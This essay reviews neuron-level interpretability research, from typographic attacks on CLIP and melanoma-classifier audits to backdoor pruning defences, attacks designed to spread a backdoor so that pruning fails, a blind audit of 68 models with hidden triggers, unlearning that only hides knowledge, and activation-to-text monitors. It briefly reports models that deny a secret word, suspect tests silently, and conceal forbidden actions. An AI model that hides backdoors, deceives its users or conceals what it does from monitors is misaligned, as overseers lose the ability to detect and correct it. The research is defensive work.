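*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* found "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by looking for neurons that responded to particular text. None of these is the name of its class, so studying the neurons revealed a weakness that trying class names would have missed. But the researchers found "shark" just by trying short class names, so nobody needs to study neurons to fool the model. The results fit the explanation that multimodal neurons cause the confusion. Switching off the finance neuron to see whether "$$$" still worked would have been a more direct test, but the paper doesn't report one.

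### Attention heads in later versions of CLIP

The CLIP models in that study were convolutional networks. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) studied transformer versions in five sizes and found that written labels still mislead them. These transformers divide the picture into patches and gather information from them in one extra token, whose final vector summarises the image. Probes trained to read the misleading word from that token did badly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half of the network, and were over 99% accurate at the last layer of every model. Attention layers made the word easier to read, while MLP layers tended to make it harder.

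They then looked for the attention heads responsible by adding text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and calculating, for each head:

text score = attention to patches with text / attention to all patches

Only a few heads scored unusually high, all in the second half of the network. Starting with the highest scores, the researchers stopped heads from writing to the summary token. They kept a head switched off only if this improved accuracy on mislabelled pictures, and they ended the search before accuracy on normal pictures fell by one percentage point. They switched off at most about 10% of the heads in any model.

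In the second-largest model, accuracy on mislabelled pictures rose from 46.7% to 68.8%, while accuracy on the same kinds of pictures without labels fell from 83.2% to 82.6%. Misleading text had lowered this model's accuracy by about 37 points and now lowered it by about 14, so the heads explain much of the weakness but not all. The search considered only attention heads, so these models may also have MLP neurons that respond to both a thing and its name. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) found such neurons in a language model that had been given images, and changing them could remove a concept from the model's captions.

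The repair makes the model less useful for reading signs or documents, because it ignores writing. It also protects only the summary token. Many chatbots that accept images use the vectors of all the patches, so text in an image can still affect them. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) describes a way to find the heads without labelled text and adjust them while the model is running, so that it loses less of its normal performance.

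### A search engine for neurons

Goh's team found the finance neuron by browsing. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, made this kind of search automatic. For each neuron of the model under study, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most, usually 30, and crops them to the part that matters to the neuron. A separate CLIP-type model turns each crop into a vector, and the average of these vectors is the neuron's position in a space of meanings. The same model can place a word or phrase in that space, so a researcher can type "watermark" and get a list of the closest neurons:

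match = similarity(neuron, phrase) − similarity(neuron, empty phrase)

A neuron's match to "watermark" is its cosine similarity to that word minus its similarity to an empty phrase. The subtraction removes similarity unrelated to watermarks. If the two similarities are 0.30 and 0.22, the match is 0.08. In one analysis of ImageNet classifiers, neurons whose best match was below 0.025 got no label.

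Neurons that match no expected concept can be the most informative. In an audit of how a ResNet-50 recognises oxen, Dreyer and colleagues listed features that should matter, such as horns, then looked at neurons that influenced the classifier but matched nothing on the list. These included neurons for Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. They then generated pictures that contained such features but no ox. A person, a palm tree or a cart alone rarely caused the model to mistake the picture for an ox, but when a picture contained all three, "ox" was among the model's top five answers more than half the time. They also audited 26 other classes and found that the model used irrelevant or background features for every one, such as snow for shovels.

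### Checking the labels with generated images

A label from SemanticLens depends on another model's judgement of a few top images, so it could be wrong. To check the labels, Dreyer and colleagues used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 40 pictures of every concept on the list. They ran these through the classifier and gave each neuron's label a score:

label score = (average activation on the label's pictures − lowest average for any concept) / (highest average − lowest average)

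Suppose a neuron labelled "strawberry" has an average activation of 6 on the generated images of strawberries, and its averages for other concepts range from 1 to 9. The score is (6 − 1)/(9 − 1), or about 0.63. A score of 1 means no other concept on the list activates the neuron more.

For 200 neurons in the last feature layer of the ResNet-50, the labels SemanticLens chose from the ImageNet class names scored 0.75 on average, compared with 0.06 for random labels. Two earlier labelling methods scored 0.71 and 0.80. When SemanticLens chose from a longer list that included colours, textures and parts of objects, its score fell to 0.45. In the first layers, random labels scored about 0.5, so the test gave little evidence of whether labels there were right.

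Testing a label on newly generated pictures has an advantage over judging it by the images that suggested it. But, like precision, the score doesn't penalise a label for leaving things out, so "strawberry" could get a perfect score for a neuron that fires equally on strawberries and fire engines.

### An audit of a melanoma classifier

Dreyer and colleagues also audited a classifier that separates melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other skin conditions. They trained a VGG-16 network on a public collection of skin photographs and examined the 512 neurons in its second-to-last layer. Their list of features that the model should use came from the ABCDE rule, a checklist dermatologists use for melanoma (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving). They also listed features it should ignore, such as hair, rulers and plasters.

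Some neurons matched the checklist, including ones for a blue-white veil over the lesion and for irregular streaks. Others responded to red skin, blue plasters or the scale bar of a ruler. The red-skin and plaster neurons contributed strongly to the answer "not melanoma", and the ruler neurons contributed slightly more to "melanoma". A model like this might label a melanoma "not melanoma" because the skin around it is red. Ordinary testing would not have exposed this, because none of the test photographs with red skin or a plaster showed a melanoma.

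The researchers tried two repairs. In the first, they removed 40 of the 512 neurons, all labelled as responding to irrelevant features, without retraining the network. In the second, they deleted training photographs that contained these features, pasted artificial versions onto random others so that a plaster no longer predicted the diagnosis, and retrained the network. Both repairs slightly improved accuracy on photographs without irrelevant features, with accuracy on melanomas rising from 71.4% to 72.8%.

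To test whether the models had stopped relying on these features, the researchers added rulers, plasters or a red tint to clean photographs. Removing the neurons helped only a little. With the red tint, the pruned model's accuracy on conditions other than melanoma still fell by more than 20%. Only retraining made the model much less sensitive to the added features, but the retraining used artificially added features much like those in the test.

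Other neurons probably carried the same information as the 40, as happened with the neurons for the word after "an". The test may also be part of the explanation. The red tint made the model less accurate on the other conditions, but should have made it more accurate if the model treats red skin as evidence against melanoma. The tint covers the lesion as well as the skin around it, so it may have changed features unrelated to the red-skin neurons.

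There is also some doubt about the medical labels. They came from WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on skin images, and the researchers could not check them with generated pictures because Stable Diffusion can't make realistic skin lesions. Hufe and colleagues found that misleading text in a picture lowered WhyLesionCLIP's accuracy on melanoma by up to 22%. Nobody has shown that this affected the audit, but weaknesses in a model used to label neurons can lead to errors in the labels.

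### Looking for the neurons behind a planted trigger

In a *backdoor* attack, someone tampers with a model's training so that it gives an answer the attacker chose whenever an input contains a secret trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a photograph, and otherwise behaves normally. The first neuron-based defences assumed that a few neurons carry the trigger's effect, and that a defender with some clean images can find and remove those neurons without knowing the trigger.

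*Fine-pruning*, from 2018, looks for neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images. If one neuron's average activation on clean photographs is 3 and another's is 0.01, the second contributes almost nothing to the network's output on those photographs and may respond only to the trigger. The defender removes the least active neurons and briefly retrains the network to repair any damage. This fails if the trigger works through neurons that are also active on clean images.

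*Adversarial neuron pruning*, from 2021, looks for neurons that are unusually sensitive to small changes in their weights. The defender searches for the small changes that harm the model most. Such changes can set off the backdoor without the trigger, which exposes the neurons behind it. The method works best when the backdoor depends on a few very sensitive neurons.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested these two defences and two newer ones against 12 known attacks on a small image classifier in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*. Without any defence, the attacks succeeded 99% of the time on average. The table shows averages over the 12 attacks, and its last column shows results for a new attack that they designed to spread its effect over the whole network.

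| Defence | Neurons it removes | Attacks cut to under 10% success | Average success afterwards | Accuracy lost, in points | Success of the spread-out attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | Silent on clean images | 4 of 12 | 56% | 0.9 | 99.7% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | Sensitive to small weight changes | 8 of 12 | 16% | 1.9 | 94.0% |
| Channel Lipschitz pruning | Able to amplify small input changes, judging by the weights | 9 of 12 | 23% | 2.0 | 87.9% |
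| Reconstructive neuron pruning | Exposed by making the model forget and relearn its normal task | 6 of 12 | 23% | 3.8 | 85.2% |

To see why the older attacks were vulnerable, Xu and colleagues measured how much each neuron's output changed when they added the trigger to an image. In models with an ordinary backdoor, some neurons changed far more than the rest, and pruning can remove these with little damage to the model. If the effect is spread over hundreds of neurons that the model also uses for normal images, a defender can't remove it without damaging the model. The measurement can't serve as a defence because it requires the trigger.

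Two other attack studies report the same trade-off. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) found that fine-pruning could not remove its backdoor while keeping the model accurate. In *Robust Watermarks Meet Backdoored Models* (2026), three kinds of pruning damaged an image encoder's normal function before they weakened the trigger much. Attackers who knew the defences designed these tests, so the results show that pruning can fail but don't measure how often it would fail against real-world attacks.

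As with the melanoma classifier, retraining often did better than removing neurons. One method, which retrains the network while limiting unusually large weights, cut the success rates of all 12 older attacks to below 25%. It was less reliable on larger images from 200 ImageNet classes, where three of eight attacks still succeeded more than 75% of the time. The spread-out attack also still worked about 80% of the time on the small classifier.

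### Why neurons are easier to find here than in language models

Researchers can describe much of what should matter in a picture before they examine the network. People have marked lamps and wheels in thousands of images, which made Network Dissection possible, and dermatologists can say which features indicate melanoma. Researchers have no comparable list of the features that should determine whether a chatbot refuses a request.

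The melanoma classifier also has only two possible answers, and the audit covered a layer of 512 neurons, compared with 458,752 in all of Llama-3.1-8B. A researcher can paste a ruler into a photograph without changing the mole, so any change in the diagnosis must come from the ruler or the pasting. It is harder to make a request to a language model harmful without changing the rest of its meaning. Researchers can also tell that "piggy bank" is the wrong label for a dog without using a second model, which they often need when judging refusals.

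Defenders lack the last of these advantages against backdoors. If they don't know the trigger, they have no wrong answers to trace back to neurons, and must look for indirect signs, such as silent or sensitive neurons, which an attacker can avoid creating. The same difficulty arises with behaviour planted in language models. The other advantages also shrink as image models become more general, because a chatbot that can discuss any photograph has no short list of correct answers, and no checklist covers everything it should notice.

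## Detecting, steering and auditing with neurons

People who audit language models usually train an extra tool, such as a probe. In a project under Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap tested whether a model's own neurons could be used instead. They tried neurons as detectors of harmful text and as steering vectors. They also tried using them to find hidden behaviour in finetuned models and to check whether a model has really lost knowledge that its developers tried to delete.

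### Choosing neurons without labelled examples

A model with half a million neurons may have only a handful that suit a given purpose. To find them, Shone and Dunlap used the passages that activate each neuron most strongly, the automatic description of when it fires, and the J-lens reading of its output vector. They selected neurons with either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. A similarity search typically turns the query and all the descriptions into vectors, then returns the neurons whose descriptions are closest to the query.

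Suppose an engineer wants to find messages in which one person threatens another. In this invented example, a search for "threats" returns a neuron that fires on threats of violence, another that fires on storm warnings, and a third that fires in any heated argument and makes threatening words more likely. The storm neuron is useless for this task, although its description, "threats of severe weather", matches the query well. The argument neuron would detect threats poorly because it also fires on arguments that contain no threats, but it might work well for steering, which depends only on the neuron's output. The engineer therefore needs to know both what activates a neuron and what it outputs, and which matters more depends on the task.

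"Without labels" means only that nobody had to collect examples of the behaviour in question. Producing the descriptions still took a lot of work. Transluce's descriptions cost 4.6 cents per neuron, or about $21,000 for all of Llama-3.1-8B. But this is a one-time cost, and the same descriptions can be used for every later search, whereas a probe for threats doesn't help find fraud.

The J-lens is also noisy because its average counts every token position equally, though some positions give very noisy estimates (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). Suppose a vector's estimated effect on the score of "knife" is +0.2 at each of nine positions and −3 at a tenth, noisy one. The average is (9 × 0.2 − 3)/10, or −0.12, so the vector appears to make "knife" less likely when it usually makes it more likely.

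Their improved version, the J++ lens, sorts the activations at each layer into clusters and makes a separate estimate for each. It then combines the estimates using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. Shone and Dunlap used the original J-lens, so a better lens might improve their choice of neurons.

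### Neurons as detectors

The simplest way to use a neuron as a detector is to run the model on a text and flag the text if the neuron's activation passes a threshold. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons they chose generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

It makes sense that neurons do better than keywords, because by the time a neuron in a middle layer fires, earlier layers have combined each word with its context. A keyword search for "bomb" flags a recipe for bath bombs and misses a request that describes a bomb without using the word. A trained classifier can use the same context as a neuron, and it can also draw on hundreds of neurons, learn how much weight to give each, and set its threshold using examples of what it has to catch. Many neurons also fire on things their descriptions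 leave out, and someone who picks a neuron by its description won't know about those things until they cause false alarms.

A modest gap between detectors can matter a great deal when harmful text is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million messages are harmful. A neuron catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, while a trained classifier catches 90% and wrongly flags 0.5%. These rates are invented, but they would fit the ranking that Shone and Dunlap found. The neuron flags about 20,800 messages, of which 800 are harmful, so people checking its alarms would read about 26 messages for every harmful one they found. The classifier flags about 5,900, of which 900 are harmful, so they would read between six and seven.

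Neurons are therefore most attractive where no labelled examples exist, such as for a new kind of misuse. One sensible approach would be to use a neuron to flag the first few thousand suspicious messages, have people label them, and train a classifier on the labelled messages. Once there are labels, knowing which neurons matter may add little, since random neurons predicted harmful answers almost as well as safety neurons in Chen's experiments.

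### Neurons as steering vectors

An engineer can steer a model by adding a neuron's output vector directly, whether or not the text would normally activate the neuron:

new residual stream = residual stream + strength × output vector

Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream differs from multiplying the neuron's activation. If the activation on some prompt is zero, tripling it still gives zero and changes nothing, whereas adding five times the output vector changes the residual stream on any prompt. This method doesn't depend on which texts normally activate the neuron, which removes one of the main objections to using neurons.

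Steering vectors usually come from examples instead. A common method is to record the residual stream on texts that show a behaviour and on texts that don't, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. This result is better for neurons than the one on detection, and perhaps less surprising. A steering vector only has to push the model in roughly the right direction, whereas a detector has to separate harmful text from all other text, including text its designer never thought of.

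But matching trained methods may not be enough for the hardest problems. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They had in mind a user who downloads one of the thousands of altered models that strangers have posted online and can't tell whether whoever altered it also planted a trigger. They built a steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect backdoored models with probes. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions, and no single steering adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger did better, but the user wouldn't know the trigger.

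Harabor and colleagues did not test neurons' output vectors, so those might do better. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, a warning that applies to steering of any kind. Such tests require only a single letter, which a model may still produce correctly when it can no longer write a coherent paragraph.

### Comparing a finetuned model with its base model

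Finetuning starts from the base model's weights, so every neuron in the finetuned model has a counterpart in the same place in the base model. Shone and Dunlap compared each pair to find out which neurons the training had affected. The comparison is informative only if neurons keep their old roles. If a neuron that used to respond to cooking now responded to something else, its description from the base model would be misleading. Shone and Dunlap concluded that finetuning mostly reuses the functions neurons acquired in pretraining, so the old descriptions remain useful.

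They tested this on *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately trained to have a particular fault. Some had backdoors. Others showed *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. A third group came from *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs, which may be just lists of numbers, have no visible connection to the trait.

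Each of these defeats a more obvious way of checking a model. Someone who tests a backdoored model without the trigger sees normal answers. Someone who reads the training data behind a case of subliminal learning finds nothing suspicious in it, and with emergent misalignment the data contains a problem, but a much narrower one than the model ends up with. The changes in the weights are there in all three cases, whatever the prompt. Suppose finetuning has altered a model so that a certain phrase makes it praise a brand of car. An auditor who doesn't know the phrase may still notice that many of the changes involve neurons for cars and for advertising, and can then ask the model about those subjects. (This example is invented too.)

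### A blind audit of 68 models

新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news article about the research, describes how Shone and Dunlap measured whether this helps. They used 68 *LoRA adapters*, small sets of added weights that change a model's behaviour. They took 63 from public sources and trained the other five. Fifty-eight adapters carried a hidden behaviour, and the other ten were clean controls.

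The hidden behaviours included stating false facts, exploiting flaws in a reward, and assuming the user's gender. One group of models had learned to play a game like Taboo, in which the model hints at a secret word but never says it, and denies it even when the user guesses correctly. Another model brought up Israeli food only if the year was 2027.

The auditor was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. For each model, it received a folder of files but no information about what the model had been trained to do. It audited each of the 58 models three times with each of three sets of tools, for 174 audits per set.

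| Tools | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering along the directions that finetuning changed most | 61% |
| Outputs, steering and neuron readings | 75% |

The success rate almost doubled from the first row to the last, but only part of that gain came from neurons. Steering along the changed directions, which requires no knowledge of neurons, added 21 percentage points. Neuron readings added another 14, solving a little over a third of the audits that the other tools had left unsolved. These shares depend partly on the order in which the tools were added. If the researchers had added neuron readings before steering, the readings might have accounted for more of the gain, because either tool could probably have found some of the behaviours.

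The improvement is unlikely to be luck. Across all 68 models, the auditor with neuron readings did better on 31 and worse on only one, apparently compared with the auditor that saw only the outputs. The model with the 2027 trigger shows how the readings helped. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it correctly all three times.

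Users of this method would also want to know how often the auditor wrongly flags a clean model. The percentages in the table cover only the 58 models with something hidden in them, and ten clean models are too few to measure a low rate of false alarms. If the auditor wrongly flagged one clean model in 20, there would be a 60% chance of seeing no false alarms in ten models, assuming one audit of each. At that rate, a website that hosts thousands of mostly harmless adapters would have to investigate hundreds of false alarms.

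Claude Opus 5.5 also graded each answer by comparing it with a description of what the researchers had trained the model to do. It may have been too generous to answers that resembled its own. It may also have seen some of the 63 public adapters, or the research behind them, in its training data. Both problems would affect all three sets of tools, so they cast more doubt on the 75% than on the differences between the rows.

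The larger question is how far the result extends beyond planted behaviour. An adapter is a small, recent change to a known model, and most of the adapters here were made for one purpose. An unwanted behaviour that develops over months of ordinary training is mixed up with everything else the model learned. An auditor could still compare two versions of the model, but the list of changed neurons would be very long, and most of the changes would be unrelated to the unwanted behaviour.

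### Unlearning that hides knowledge

*Unlearning* is training that aims to make a model forget dangerous knowledge while keeping its other abilities. Developers usually check the result with a test. One such test, WMDP-cyber, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with four options, so a model that knows nothing about the subject should score about 25% by guessing. Shone and Dunlap examined 23 models trained with various unlearning methods, and according to 新智元, some of them scored close to 25%.

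They then tested the models without the letters A to D, comparing the probabilities that each model assigns to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first for most of the questions that the model had got right before unlearning.

A harmless example shows how the two tests can disagree. Imagine asking a model that has supposedly forgotten geography for the capital of Australia. When it has to answer with a letter, it picks each of the four options equally often. But it gives the word "Canberra" a probability of 0.4%, "Sydney" 0.2%, and "Melbourne" and "Perth" less than 0.1% each. All four probabilities are very low, perhaps because unlearning has steered the model away from the whole subject, but their order still reflects what the model learned about Australia.

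This test also has weaknesses. The model only has to rank a right answer supplied by the researcher, which is easier than producing it, so the result does not show that a malicious user could get the information by asking. Correct answers may also be recognisable by their style, such as greater length or more typical phrases. A model that had never been trained on cybersecurity would then do better than 25%. Looking only at questions the model got right before unlearning makes this worse, because it favours questions with such clues. A good comparison would be a model of the same size whose training data never contained the subject.

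The evidence from inside the models is harder to explain away. When Shone and Dunlap changed the internal activity of some models, answers that unlearning had pushed down returned to first place, even though the wording of the options stayed the same. In some models, text about cybersecurity acts like a backdoor trigger and disrupts the model's calculations. In others, the calculations run more or less normally and seem to reach the answer partway through the network, but the last layers suppress it. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

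新智元 adds that the methods that looked most successful on the ordinary exam work like a backdoor. If so, a developer who picks an unlearning method by its exam score will tend to choose one that disrupts the exam. Researchers already suspected that unlearning hides facts. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger found that models could regain 88% of their original accuracy on facts they had supposedly forgotten, but they did not examine the models' internals and could not say how the facts were hidden. Lee's team found something similar in GPT-2, where preference training left the neurons for toxic text in place and made them less active.

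Hiding dangerous knowledge without erasing it still makes a chatbot safer in ordinary use, especially if the company keeps the weights private. The protection is much weaker for an openly released model, because anyone can alter the weights. A developer who wrongly believes the knowledge is gone may also release a model they would otherwise have kept private.

Real deletion would be difficult, as the companion study by Shone and Dunlap shows. By 新智元's account, removing a fact took changes to between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts they tried. After they intervened on the neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead of Gabriel García Márquez. It had lost the fact but kept enough related knowledge to name another famous Latin American writer. A model that had truly forgotten a subject might therefore give fluent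 wrong answers about it, and Shone and Dunlap suggest that some hallucinations may arise in a similar way. Neurons also serve several subjects at once, so deleting the "John" neuron to remove knowledge of a password cracker would interfere with answers about the Gospels.

### Translating activity into text

Ten days after Shone and Dunlap published their study, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team was changing direction. The team had long aimed to explain completely how models work by breaking them down into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact, but this has proven difficult. The team now prioritizes work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, as its members wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*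 in December 2025.

One reason Lindsey gives is that reading what models write is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Another reason is that Claude and other models have carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People investigating these incidents want to know what was happening inside the model when it acted.

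The tools that Lindsey's team finds more tractable translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first receives the residual stream from one token in one layer and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second receives only that text and tries to reconstruct the original numbers. Training rewards both for making the reconstruction accurate, and the researchers measure their success like this:

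variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean)

Suppose each activation were a single number, with values of 1, 3 and 5 on three tokens. Their mean is 3, and their average squared distance from it is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or 2.67. If the second model reconstructs them as 2, 3 and 4, the average squared error is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67, and the variance explained is 1 − 0.67/2.67, or 0.75. The real tool's variance explained began at 0.3 to 0.4, after preliminary training on summaries of text, and ended at 0.6 to 0.8.

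The explanations helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in another language. In an automated test, agents with this tool were better than agents without it at identifying what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. They could succeed even without the data that had caused the problem, which earlier methods had needed.

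The tool also produces false details. Given a passage that refers to a historical dynasty, it may name a king who doesn't appear in the passage. Training rewards the text only for helping the second model rebuild the numbers, not for being true, and naming a wrong king from the right dynasty may help nearly as much as naming no king. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are false, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens. They therefore read the explanations for themes and check them by other means.

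One such check was to edit an explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changed to match. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a man who grabbed a carrot, and the explanation suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers replaced the explanation's references to rabbits with references to mice, converted both versions back into numbers, and steered the model along the difference between them. The model then stopped ending on "rabbit" and most often ended on "mouse" or "house", but the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the endings were odd.

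The tool's results are harder to check when they concern what a model believes. They suggested that Opus 4.6 sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so, but there is no independent record of such suspicions to compare them with. The researchers could only show that the results changed as expected, with the tool detecting suspicion more often in test conversations than in real ones, and less often after they rewrote a test to be more realistic.

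Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Translated text can express a complicated idea, such as a guess about the user's native language, that would be hard to piece together from a list of active neurons. However, translation requires training two more models for each model studied. By contrast, a neuron's activation can be measured directly, without a language model having to put it into words. The neuron's description comes from many texts and may be wrong, but researchers can test it once and then rely on the result.

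These strengths suggest using translated text to form a hypothesis and neurons to check it. The 68-model audit doesn't show how much either would add to the other, because none of its three sets of tools included translated text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), who survey the whole field in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, consider it unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the serious failures that tests of behaviour handle badly. The audit provides some evidence that they can help, since the 2027 trigger was a failure of this kind. But researchers had planted the trigger and knew the answer when they marked the results.
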